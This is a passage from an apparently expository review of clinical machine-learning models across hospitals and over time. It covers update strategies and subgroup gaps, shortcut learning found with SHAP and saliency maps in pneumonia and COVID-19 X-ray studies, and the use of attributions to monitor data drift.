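An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a model is correct for 80% of patients, and an update raises this to 84% for a majority of 900 but lowers it to 60% for a minority of 100. Overall accuracy rises to 81.6%. Updating on new data can have this effect if the data include few minority patients, or if the same readings mean something different for those patients.

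In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) looked for both instability and gaps between groups. They used four public data sets covering 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes who wore continuous glucose monitors. Their logistic regression models classified each patient's week as high or low risk. A high-risk week had more than three episodes of glucose above 250 mg/dL, each lasting at least three hours.

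The researchers divided each data set into six batches by date and compared four update strategies. The table gives the gap in sensitivity, in percentage points, between two groups of patients that differ by sex, age, or the caregiver's education or income. The arbitrariness score is higher when retrained models disagree more.

| Update strategy | AUROC | Sex gap | Age gap | Education gap | Income gap | Arbitrariness |
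|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 | 0.11 |
| Random subset of all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 0.09–0.10 |
| Full retraining | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 0.07–0.08 |

Full retraining was the most stable strategy. Compared with full retraining, training on only the latest batch produced wider gaps by age (5 points), education (3) and income (2), but a narrower gap by sex (3). Bilionis and colleagues write that this strategy "consistently amplified" disparities, but that is inconsistent with their figures for sex. Leaving the model unchanged was no safer, since it produced the widest gaps by sex and education.

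Training on the random subset, which was about the size of one batch, matched the AUROC of full retraining. This suggests that variety in the training data mattered more for AUROC than quantity. Stability seems to have depended more on quantity, because the subset's arbitrariness score was closer to the latest batch's than to full retraining's.

The batches were very small, averaging about 17 to 30 participants. Each data set had only 99 to 181 participants, and each participant belonged to only one batch. The poor results from the latest batch may therefore reflect too few patients rather than a problem with recent data. A large hospital's latest batch might contain thousands of patients.

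Between consecutive versions, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped. The study counted patients as unstable if more than 20% of their predictions flipped across all updates. Instability affected 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones, and 4.2% of older and 1.3% of younger patients. If the two income groups were equal in size, the difference would be only four or five people. The pattern is a reason to monitor flips by group, but it is weak evidence that updates generally destabilise predictions for poorer patients.

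Bilionis and colleagues also tried withholding predictions for patients who looked unlike those in the training data. Overall performance generally improved, but the system withheld predictions more often from patients in lower-income households. Of these patients, 8.4% lost more than a tenth of their weekly predictions, compared with 5.3% of patients in higher-income households. A safeguard can therefore leave one group with less help from the model, even if the predictions that group receives are more reliable.

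These data came from clinical trials of diabetes care. Hospital data would add changes in testing, charting and treatment, and a neural network might respond differently from logistic regression. The study's measures are therefore more useful than its ranking of update strategies.

### When another hospital's data lower accuracy

Adding data from another hospital gives a model more examples but can make its training data less representative of the patients it will serve. Shen, Raji and Chen tested this trade-off in *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) with records from 12 American intensive care units in the eICU database. They trained models to predict death using 1,500 patients from each hospital and tested them on 400.

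Adding one hospital's data could help or harm. Data from hospital 443 raised AUROC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. The researchers then trained a second model to tell two hospitals' patients apart, and used its scores to measure how different the hospitals were. At hospital 199, the choice of added data made the following difference to a logistic regression model:

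| Training data | AUROC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 alone | 0.842 |
| With the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| With a mixture from all the hospitals | 0.842 |
| With the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

These differences are small for a test set of 400 patients, which would contain only 20 to 40 deaths at the 5% to 10% death rates found in most of these hospitals. The similarity score was also a rough guide. The correlation between a training hospital's distance and the resulting change in performance was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Simple comparisons of the hospitals' age, sex and race distributions or death rates showed no significant correlation. A hospital can use the score to choose which data to try first, but it still has to test the resulting model on its own patients.

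Whether outside data help or harm also depends on the type of model. At hospital 443, even data from the three least similar hospitals slightly improved an LSTM, a neural network like the one used in Toronto. But outside data can still harm a neural network, as they did at Toronto's academic hospitals.

Choosing similar hospitals did not reliably protect subgroups either. At hospital 443, adding the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 58% to 83%. At hospital 199, the same strategy lowered it from 75% to 50%, although overall AUROC rose. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the drop. A release test based only on AUROC would have shown an improvement, so the hospital would have had no reason to collect more data to check whether the drop was real.

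## How explanation methods expose hospital-specific shortcuts, and where they mislead

Accuracy tests can show that a model does worse at a new hospital, or in one group of patients after an update, but not why. Explanation methods have helped researchers trace such failures to shortcuts, but they can also make a model that relies on a shortcut look medically sound.

### Additive models and SHAP values

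Some models are simple enough to read directly. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds(risk) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Suppose the intercept b is −3, a patient's heart rate adds 0.5 and their blood lactate adds 1.1, so the log-odds are −1.4, a risk of about 20%. Plotting the heart-rate curve shows exactly how the model uses heart rate. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line, while an explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds more flexible curves from many small decision trees. A purely additive model can't make the effect of one input on the log-odds depend on another, for example by giving high lactate more weight when blood pressure is low.

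Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no such curves, so developers calculate attributions afterwards. SHAP does this with the Shapley formula from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when the inputs in a set S have the patient's values and the other inputs vary as they do among a group of reference patients. With n inputs in total,

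SHAP value of input i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

summed over every set S that does not contain i. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The SHAP value is therefore the average change in the prediction when input i joins, over every order in which the inputs could join.

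Take a risk score with two inputs, and suppose that a quarter of the reference patients fall into each cell of this table.

| | Normal blood pressure | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lactate | 5% | 20% |
| High lactate | 15% | 50% |

The average prediction is 22.5%. A patient with high lactate and low blood pressure has a predicted risk of 50%, and SHAP divides the 27.5-percentage-point difference across these two features. If lactate is added first, it raises the prediction by 10 points to 32.5%, and blood pressure adds the other 17.5. If blood pressure is added first, it contributes 12.5 points and lactate contributes 15. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders, giving 12.5 points for lactate and 15 for blood pressure.

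These SHAP values depend on the reference patients as well as the model. If all the reference patients had normal readings, the same patient would get 20 points for lactate and 25 for blood pressure. Two hospitals that compare SHAP values therefore need the same reference group.

In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to sepsis models with 40 inputs. Forty inputs form more than a trillion possible sets, so software usually estimates SHAP values from a sample of sets or uses the model's structure to reduce computation. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues also note that researchers often judge only qualitatively whether such explanations make clinical sense.

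### Saliency maps and concept-based models

Grad-CAM is a common way to make a saliency map for a convolutional network, a type of neural network that detects patterns in images. The network's last convolutional layer contains many small grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.

The software first runs an X-ray through the network and stores these grids. It then calculates how much the score y for a diagnosis would change if each cell changed slightly. Averaging these slopes over the Z cells of grid A_k gives that pattern a single weight:

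α_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j).

Next, it adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

Map(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k · A_k(i, j)).

Finally, it enlarges the map to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

Suppose one pattern has a weight of 0.5 and another has a weight of −0.3. A cell where their strengths are 4 and 0 gets a value of 2. A cell where they are 2 and 5 gets −0.5, which the method sets to zero, so the map hides evidence against the diagnosis. The map is also coarse. If the grid has 7 × 7 cells and the X-ray is 35 cm wide, each cell is about 5 cm wide.

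A bigger limitation is that the map shows which regions influenced the network's output, but not which features in those regions did. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* presents Grad-CAM pictures of three CT slices as evidence that its model is "paying attention to relevant locations". A coloured patch of lung in these pictures could reflect disease or a texture produced by the scanner. Three slices also cannot show what the model relies on in other patients.

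Concept-based models avoid some of this ambiguity. They first estimate findings that doctors use, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart, and then calculate the diagnosis from those findings alone. A doctor can correct a wrong finding and see how the diagnosis changes. But developers need training labels for every finding, and the finding scores can carry unrelated information. If X-rays showing fluid score 0.93 at one hospital and 0.91 at another, the model's last step can use that difference to tell the hospitals apart. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes the difference, but also hides real uncertainty about the finding.

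### A pneumonia model that could exploit the hospital's identity

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. The researchers trained the same kind of network on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table gives each trained network's AUROC on each group of test images.

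| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals gave an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but hardly changed the results within either hospital. Most of the apparent improvement came from the model ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the two hospitals' pneumonia images but only 20% of their other images. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

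Zech and colleagues then varied the difference in pneumonia prevalence between Mount Sinai and NIH while keeping the overall share at 5%. When the share was 5% at both hospitals, AUROC was 0.739 on their combined test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUROC rose to 0.899 on the combined images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in prevalence inflated the internal result. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia.

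External testing and this experiment revealed the problem without any explanation method. The researchers instead used saliency maps to study how a network could recognise the hospital an image came from. They trained a separate network for this task, and it correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Maps similar to Grad-CAM highlighted the image corners and the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right.

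Removing the tokens would probably not have hidden the hospital's identity. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. A map that highlights the lungs therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the lung region may reveal where the X-ray was taken. These maps also come from the network that recognised hospitals, so they can't show which features the pneumonia model used.

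Shortcuts can also exist within a single hospital. Another network made no errors on the test images when distinguishing Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The researchers discovered the visible differences, such as inverted colours, only by looking through the images.

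### COVID-19 models that relied on markers and shoulders

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) tested what networks learn from such data.

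DeGrave and colleagues built two data sets. The first, like those in the earlier studies, combined 408 COVID-19 images from publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from NIH. The second contained 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the region of Valencia in Spain. They trained networks on each data set and tested them on both. The networks achieved AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from their training sources, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the data set they had not been trained on, losing roughly half to 60% of their advantage over chance.

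Simpler networks had the same problem. The drop also remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so differing definitions of a positive case were not the main cause.

To find the shortcuts, they used a saliency method called Expected Gradients. It starts with a reference image x′, blends it gradually into the patient's image x, and tracks how each pixel affects the output f along the way:

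Attribution of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

The average covers many COVID-negative reference images and values of α between 0 and 1. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, image edges and the diaphragm.

The researchers also trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the brightness of the lungs, which can be a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The diagnostic networks reliably gave the redrawn images the opposite diagnosis. Together, the changes were enough to reverse a prediction, but this result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

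Editing a single feature tests more directly whether the network relies on it. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the negative image's log-odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising its predicted probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the output more. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, but its predicted probability was still about 99%, so the marker was not the only feature the network relied on.

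Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the predicted risk, and positive images in that data set tended to show the shoulders higher up. These tests are strong evidence of what changed the output for particular images, but the random patches can't show how often this happens in other patients. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with problems becoming clear only across many.

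External testing had already revealed a problem, and the maps and edits helped identify it. They can also uncover a shortcut that an external test misses. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect the direction of the X-ray beam in both data sets. If sicker patients at both hospitals are more often X-rayed from the front, a network can use the beam direction to predict disease and still do well in the external test.

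### What later imaging research adds

Later research suggests that shortcut learning extends beyond these early networks, although careful data collection can reduce it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites evidence that it is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that more data do not necessarily prevent it. The paper recommends checking the images before training.

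*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes one such check, which uses models called "detectives", each designed to detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in image sharpness. If a detective can distinguish positive from negative images, the data contain that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public data set assembled by computer scientists, but not in three data sets curated by medical professionals. A clean result covers only the features tested, so an unusual text marker could still go unnoticed.

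Recent networks also differ in how easily they reveal an image's source. The router that chose between adapters for chest X-rays identified the source far less accurately than the 2018 hospital detector did. But the router used features from a frozen model, so its errors don't show that the images themselves had become harder to tell apart. A network's age and size don't show whether it uses shortcuts, so hospitals need to check each new model and its training data.

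### Why intensive-care models transferred poorly between Dresden and Boston

In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked whether readable models transfer better than complex ones. They used records of 25,062 intensive-care patients from a university hospital in Dresden and 94,458 records from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. All the models used the same 28 routine measurements, such as heart rate and blood tests.

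The readable models were logistic regression, a decision tree and two additive models, including an EBM. The complex ones were XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network. The table shows the smallest and largest drops in AUROC among the six models when they were moved to the other hospital.

| Prediction | Dresden model tested in Boston | Boston model tested in Dresden |
|---|---|---|
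| Death in intensive care | 0.065 (logistic regression) to 0.115 (neural network) | 0.061 (logistic regression) to 0.102 (neural network) |
| Stay of at least seven days | 0.008 (logistic regression) to 0.089 (neural network) | 0.150 (logistic regression) to 0.201 (XGBoost) |
| Return within 72 hours | 0.012 (decision tree) to 0.096 (neural network) | 0.043 (logistic regression) to 0.092 (XGBoost) |

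Some of each drop may reflect a harder prediction task at the new hospital rather than a failure to transfer. For long stays, even the best locally trained model had an AUROC of 0.737 in Dresden, compared with 0.784 in Boston. But the simpler models also did better in absolute terms after transfer. Among the transferred models, the EBM predicted death best in both directions, and logistic regression predicted long stays best.

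The study covers only one pair of hospitals. Its significance tests treat the 25 evaluations per model as independent, although the evaluations reuse the same patients in different combinations. The advantage of simple models is therefore less certain than the p-values suggest. Using simpler models also won't solve every problem with shortcuts, since simpler networks did no better in the COVID-19 study.

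#### When local data became enough

The researchers then trained models to predict death in Dresden patients, using data from between 250 and 16,000 of them. They compared each model with one of the same type trained on the same data plus 55,832 Boston patients. The break-even point is the number of Dresden patients above which adding the Boston data no longer helped.

| Model | Break-even point | Approximate deaths among these patients |
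|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 28 |
| EBM | 1,250 | 71 |
| XGBoost | 4,250 | 242 |

The number of deaths is estimated from Dresden's overall death rate of 5.7%. This number matters because a model needs examples of the outcome, so a hospital with fewer deaths might need data from more patients.

These figures apply to simple pooling. With 500 Dresden patients in the pool, Boston patients outnumbered them by more than 100 to one, and the 28 inputs did not identify the hospital. A model trained in Boston and then fine-tuned in Dresden might have a different break-even point. The result is still useful to a hospital considering outside data, because a simple local model may need only a few hundred patients to compete with a pooled one.

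#### What the effect plots revealed

To investigate why the models transferred poorly, Bohlen and colleagues plotted how each input affected the predicted risk of death. They read the curves directly from logistic regression and the EBM, and used SHAP values for XGBoost. Models from both hospitals had learned similar relationships between heart rate and risk. In the EBM, risk was lowest at 70 to 80 beats per minute and rose above and below that range.

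The curves showed that lower inspired oxygen, the share of oxygen in the air a patient breathes, raised the predicted risk in models trained in Boston but lowered it in models trained in Dresden. Differences in record-keeping probably explain this. Dresden's records give 21%, the level in ordinary air, for patients who are not on a ventilator, while almost half of the Boston patients had no value recorded. A Boston model used in Dresden could therefore assign a higher risk to patients who need no extra oxygen. The hospital can use the curves to identify which data to check, whereas an accuracy test would show only that something had gone wrong.

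The effect of albumin, a blood protein, was harder to explain. Its average level was similar at both hospitals, but higher albumin lowered the predicted risk in Boston's models and raised it in Dresden's. Medical research supports the Boston pattern. Bohlen and colleagues suspect a confounding factor in the Dresden data. Correlated inputs could also explain the difference, since an additive model can give one input too much weight and compensate by reversing the effect of another.

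The plots did not show why complex models lost more accuracy, because logistic regression, the EBM and XGBoost had all learned similar trends, even for the problematic inputs. Bohlen and colleagues infer that the complex models also used subtler patterns specific to one hospital. The plots don't show such patterns, but the inference is plausible because a plot of one input at a time can hide effects that depend on a combination of inputs.

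### How to test an explanation

One basic test for a saliency method is to replace the network's trained parameters with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. For example, a method that only traces edges would outline the ribs and heart on any X-ray and might look convincing. A map that passes this test depends on the parameters, but it may still highlight the wrong regions.

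Another test compares the map with a radiologist's outline of the disease. A common measure is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area covered by either one. If the map covers 100 squares, the outline covers 60 and they share 40, the score is 40/120, or 0.33. A low score could mean that the map misrepresents what the network relies on, or that the map is right and the network relies on the wrong part of the image. For example, a map that correctly showed that a COVID-19 network relied on text markers would score badly.

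Two explanation methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk if lactate, blood pressure or both are abnormal, and 10% if neither is. For a patient with both abnormalities, changing just one to normal leaves the risk at 40%, so a method that removes one input at a time gives both a score of zero. SHAP, with a healthy patient as the reference, gives each 15 percentage points because it divides the whole 30-point difference between them.

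Correlated inputs cause a similar problem within SHAP. Suppose a model uses only lactate, and predicts a 40% risk when lactate is high and 10% when it is normal. Half of all patients have high lactate, so the average prediction is 25%. Half of all patients have low blood pressure, and 90% of those also have high lactate.

For a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, one version of SHAP varies the inputs it leaves out independently. It attributes all 15 points to lactate and none to blood pressure, which correctly describes the model's calculation. Another version fills in the left-out inputs with values typical of similar patients. Low blood pressure alone then raises the expected prediction to 37%, because patients with low blood pressure usually have high lactate. This version attributes 9 points to lactate and 6 to blood pressure, even though the model never uses blood pressure.

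Varying inputs independently has a drawback too, because it can create combinations that almost never occur in real patients, and a complex model's output for them may be meaningless. A hospital therefore needs to know which version of SHAP produced an explanation before concluding from it that a model relies on a particular measurement.

### Why a faithful explanation does not make a model reliable

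An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. This doesn't establish that the model uses medically sensible features or that it will work at the next hospital. In the COVID-19 study, the marker swaps supported the saliency maps for the images tested, but the markers that the maps highlighted are medically irrelevant.

A feature that makes medical sense at one hospital may not work at another. The Boston models associated higher albumin with a lower risk of death, as medical research would suggest, but in Dresden's records higher albumin was associated with a higher risk. Someone who had reviewed only the Boston curve would have had no reason to expect this reversal.

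A model can also transfer well between hospitals by relying on a shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network may learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapse. This could work on archived images from many hospitals, because treated patients at any hospital have tubes, but the network might miss new patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

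A saliency map that highlights medically relevant areas of the lungs is weak evidence that a network has learned to recognize the disease, because a hospital's image processing can leave traces throughout the lungs. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes an earlier study by Bassi and Attux, who found signs of bias in the data even though their maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important.

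### Written reasons from language models

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient has a fever and crackles in the right lung". These are easier to read than a list of SHAP values, but they do not directly measure what influenced the answer, because the model generates them as text, just as it generates the answer. Reasons generated after the answer cannot have caused it, while those generated first can influence it but may omit something that mattered more.

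The marker swap has an equivalent for text. A tester adds one detail to a case, such as a note that a colleague suspects a blood clot in the lung, and checks whether the answer and the written reasons both change. Suppose the note changes the diagnosis in 30 of 100 cases, but the reasons mention the colleague in only 6 of those 30. In the other 24, the explanation leaves out the detail that changed the answer.

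If the model gives a fever as its reason for a diagnosis, testers can also change the temperature to normal and run the case again. An unchanged diagnosis suggests that the fever was not necessary, though another symptom may have been enough by itself. Testers should also repeat the original case several times, because some language models give different answers to the same question.

Doctors who check only whether a model's stated reasons are medically sound could miss a hospital-specific shortcut. An explanation may list fever and crackles, which are good grounds for suspecting pneumonia, even if the model based its answer on the hospital's name in the patient's notes.

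## Using explanations to detect and diagnose changes in the data

A hospital can also use attributions to monitor a model after deployment. The detector in the Toronto study compared a model's outputs for past and recent patients. Comparing attributions instead can show which inputs now contribute differently to the output. Explanation shift is a change in the distribution of attributions when the patients change but the model does not.

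### Testing for explanation shift

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) describes a test that needs no outcome labels. Staff keep the model fixed and calculate SHAP values for new patients and for patients from a reference period who were not in the training data. They then train a second model, the detector, to predict a patient's group from the SHAP values alone. If the detector's AUROC is close to 0.5 on patients held out of its training, the two groups' SHAP values look alike. A higher AUROC indicates explanation shift, and the detector's coefficients show which inputs' contributions differ most between the groups.

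The argument for comparing SHAP values instead of predictions starts from the fact that SHAP values add up to the prediction:

f(x) = average prediction + s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x),

where sᵢ(x) is the SHAP value of input i. If two patients have different predictions, at least one of their SHAP values must differ. The same applies to groups, so if the distribution of predictions changes, the distribution of SHAP values must change too.

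The converse is false. Suppose a model predicts f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ varies evenly between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. Then the two ranges swap. Predictions still run from 1 to 3 and still cluster around 2, so a test on the outputs finds nothing. (Mougan Navarro describes their distribution as uniform, but it is triangular, which doesn't affect the argument.) In a linear model like this one, with inputs varied independently, the SHAP value of an input is

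sᵢ(x) = aᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ among the reference patients),

where aᵢ is the input's coefficient. The SHAP values of x₁ therefore move from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, and those of x₂ move down by the same amount.

A hospital might not want this alarm, though. In the example, the true outcome is still x₁ + x₂ plus noise, so the model is as accurate as before. A simple test on each input would also have detected the swap.

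SHAP values have a clearer advantage over input tests when the input that changes is one the model ignores. Its coefficient is zero, so its SHAP value stays at zero and raises no alarm. SHAP values can also reveal a changed relationship between inputs. In an experiment from *Explanation Shift* (2023), an article version of this work, the correlation between two inputs rose from 0 to 0.2 while each input kept its own distribution. Tests on each input separately found no difference, but tests on the SHAP values did, because the model had learned to multiply the two inputs. In a purely additive model, each SHAP value would have kept its distribution.

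### How attributions compare with simpler tests

Mougan Navarro also ran two tests in which the size of a shift increased in steps. One increased the correlation between two simulated inputs. The other increased the share of people in American income data who came from an ethnic group missing from the training data. The table gives the correlation between each detector's score and the size of the shift.

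| What the detector compares | Changing correlation | New group of people |
|---|---|---|
| Each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| All inputs, using a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, using a classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Ranking of inputs by importance | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SHAP values, using a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 |

SHAP values did well in both tests, but predictions did almost as well. The classifier trained on all inputs probably failed the first test because it was a logistic regression, which can't detect a change in the correlation between raw inputs. A more flexible classifier might have closed much of the gap. Logistic regression can also miss a change in SHAP values when they become more spread out but their average stays the same.

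A detector's AUROC also has no universal threshold for raising an alarm. In another test on the income data, the same shift gave AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.63, depending on the type of model and detector.

Comparing only the ranking of inputs did poorly in both tests. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, report a related problem in tree-based models trained on data such as credit and criminal-justice records. When they added noise to the inputs, the ranking by SHAP values could stay stable while performance fell. If every SHAP value doubles, for example, the ranking stays the same. Monitoring a list of the "top ten inputs" could therefore miss a fall in performance, but they did not test the full distributions of SHAP values.

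### Emergency admissions in Southampton during COVID-19

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, applied the idea to a model that predicts at triage whether an emergency patient will need hospital admission. They trained it on 40,309 attendances at Southampton General Hospital in England, starting in April 2019. They tested it on 37,367 later attendances before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 and on 4,726 between then and the end of April. AUROC fell from 0.856 before the lockdown to 0.826 after it began.

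A larger share of patients needed admission during the pandemic, which would have raised the size of SHAP values in general. To allow for this, the researchers turned each SHAP value into a share of the total for that attendance:

Share of input i = |sᵢ| / (|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₙ|).

The weekly averages of these shares rose for respiration rate, mode of arrival and the "triage discriminator", a field for details about the complaint. They fell for the two fields that record the main complaint and for the number of existing conditions.

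Most of these changes had a plausible cause. Fewer patients walked in with minor injuries, and staff recorded vital signs more often. The record system had no COVID-19 category at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put specific signs, such as low blood oxygen, in the discriminator field. A hospital could respond by adding the missing category and retraining the model to use it. However, the shares always add up to 1, so when one input's share rises, others must fall. The lower share for existing conditions may only reflect the greater contribution of vital signs.

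In the first weeks of March, some shares had already risen but AUROC had not measurably fallen. Duckworth and colleagues therefore suggest that SHAP values could prompt retraining before performance drops. But simple counts of walk-in patients and recorded vital signs changed at about the same time, and the researchers set no alarm threshold, so the study can't show that SHAP values would have given an earlier or more reliable warning.

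They also suggest tracking respiration rate as an early sign of viral outbreaks, because its share peaked in December 2019, during the flu season, and again in March 2020. One winter of data is not enough to test this suggestion.

### Later hospital studies

Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, studied 227,087 heart operations at 42 British hospitals. They trained models to predict death in hospital using operations from 2012 to 2016, and tested them on operations from 2017 to March 2019. Sharp changes in the SHAP importance of inputs coincided with drops in performance in three periods, including October to December 2017.

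This is weaker evidence for explanation shift than it seems. The researchers calculated importance each month by cross-validation, which normally means fitting new models to that month's patients. If so, the changes in importance could come from the refitted models as well as from the patients. An average month had about 2,600 operations and 70 deaths, so importance could also vary a good deal by chance.

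Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, relied mainly on simpler tests. They trained an admission model on 133,814 emergency visits to a hospital near Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then tested it every quarter on visits from 2018 to 2023. To measure changes in each input, they used the population stability index (PSI), which divides an input's values into bins:

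PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share),

summed over the bins. By convention, a PSI above 0.25 indicates a large change. The presenting complaint exceeded this in all but one quarter, and the time since a patient's last emergency visit did so in most quarters after 2020. Williams and colleagues used SHAP values only to rank the inputs, and both of these were among the six most important. Combining the two measures in this way shows staff which changed inputs the model relies on most.

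The model's average AUROC over the six years was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 on its original data. However, its calibration worsened, and its forecast of how many beds the hospital would need was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day. Retraining every six months reduced the error to 4.0 beds. The study used PSI and SHAP to identify likely contributors to the error but did not measure how much each one contributed.

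### Dividing a change in predictions among its causes

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides a change in a model's average prediction among changes in the patients. The method is simplest for a single decision tree, whose average prediction depends only on the share of patients who take each branch.

Suppose a tree predicts a 10% chance of admission for patients who don't arrive by ambulance. For those who do, it predicts 80% if their blood oxygen is low and 40% otherwise. Between two periods, the share arriving by ambulance rises from 30% to 50%, and the share of ambulance patients with low oxygen rises from 25% to 50%. The table gives the average prediction for each combination.

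| | 25% of ambulance patients have low oxygen | 50% have low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| 30% arrive by ambulance | 22% | 25% |
| 50% arrive by ambulance | 30% | 35% |

The average prediction rises by 13 percentage points, from 22% to 35%. If the ambulance share changes first, it adds 8 points and low oxygen adds 5. If low oxygen changes first, it adds 3 points and the ambulance share adds 10. As with ordinary SHAP values, the method averages each feature's contribution over the two orders, attributing 9 points to the ambulance share and 4 to low oxygen. This may help a hospital find out why its model has started to predict more admissions, but it doesn't show whether the higher predictions are correct.

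Many clinical models combine hundreds of trees. Bewley and colleagues analyse each tree separately, add an "unexplained" term for changes that its branches don't capture, and choose the tree with the smallest unexplained share. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, the average prediction of malignancy from a model of 100 trees was 25.3 percentage points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for earlier cases. The unexplained share ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% across trees. Analysis of the chosen tree attributed most of the fall to an increase in cases with low scores for a feature of the cell nucleus.

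Even when a tree leaves only a small share of the change unexplained, another tree might explain nearly as much using a different measurement, because cell measurements in tumours tend to rise and fall together. For a neural network, the method fits a separate decision tree to imitate the network's predictions, which adds another approximation.

### Why finding concept shift requires outcomes

Like the output-based detector, a test on SHAP values can miss concept shift, because a fixed model's SHAP values change only if its inputs do. Mougan Navarro acknowledges this limit, and in his example of concept shift, the SHAP values differ only after he trains a second model on the new outcomes.

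Duckworth and colleagues propose a way to use this limit. They argue that if accuracy falls while the SHAP values stay the same, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. This is a useful clue, but weekly averages can hide changes that cancel out, such as an input that contributes more for older patients and less for younger ones. The method also requires outcome labels to measure accuracy.

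With labels, a hospital can look for the changed relationship directly. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keep the old model and fit a correction to patients with known outcomes from the new hospital or period. For a yes-or-no outcome, the basic version is

log-odds(new risk) = log-odds(old risk) + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₙxₙ.

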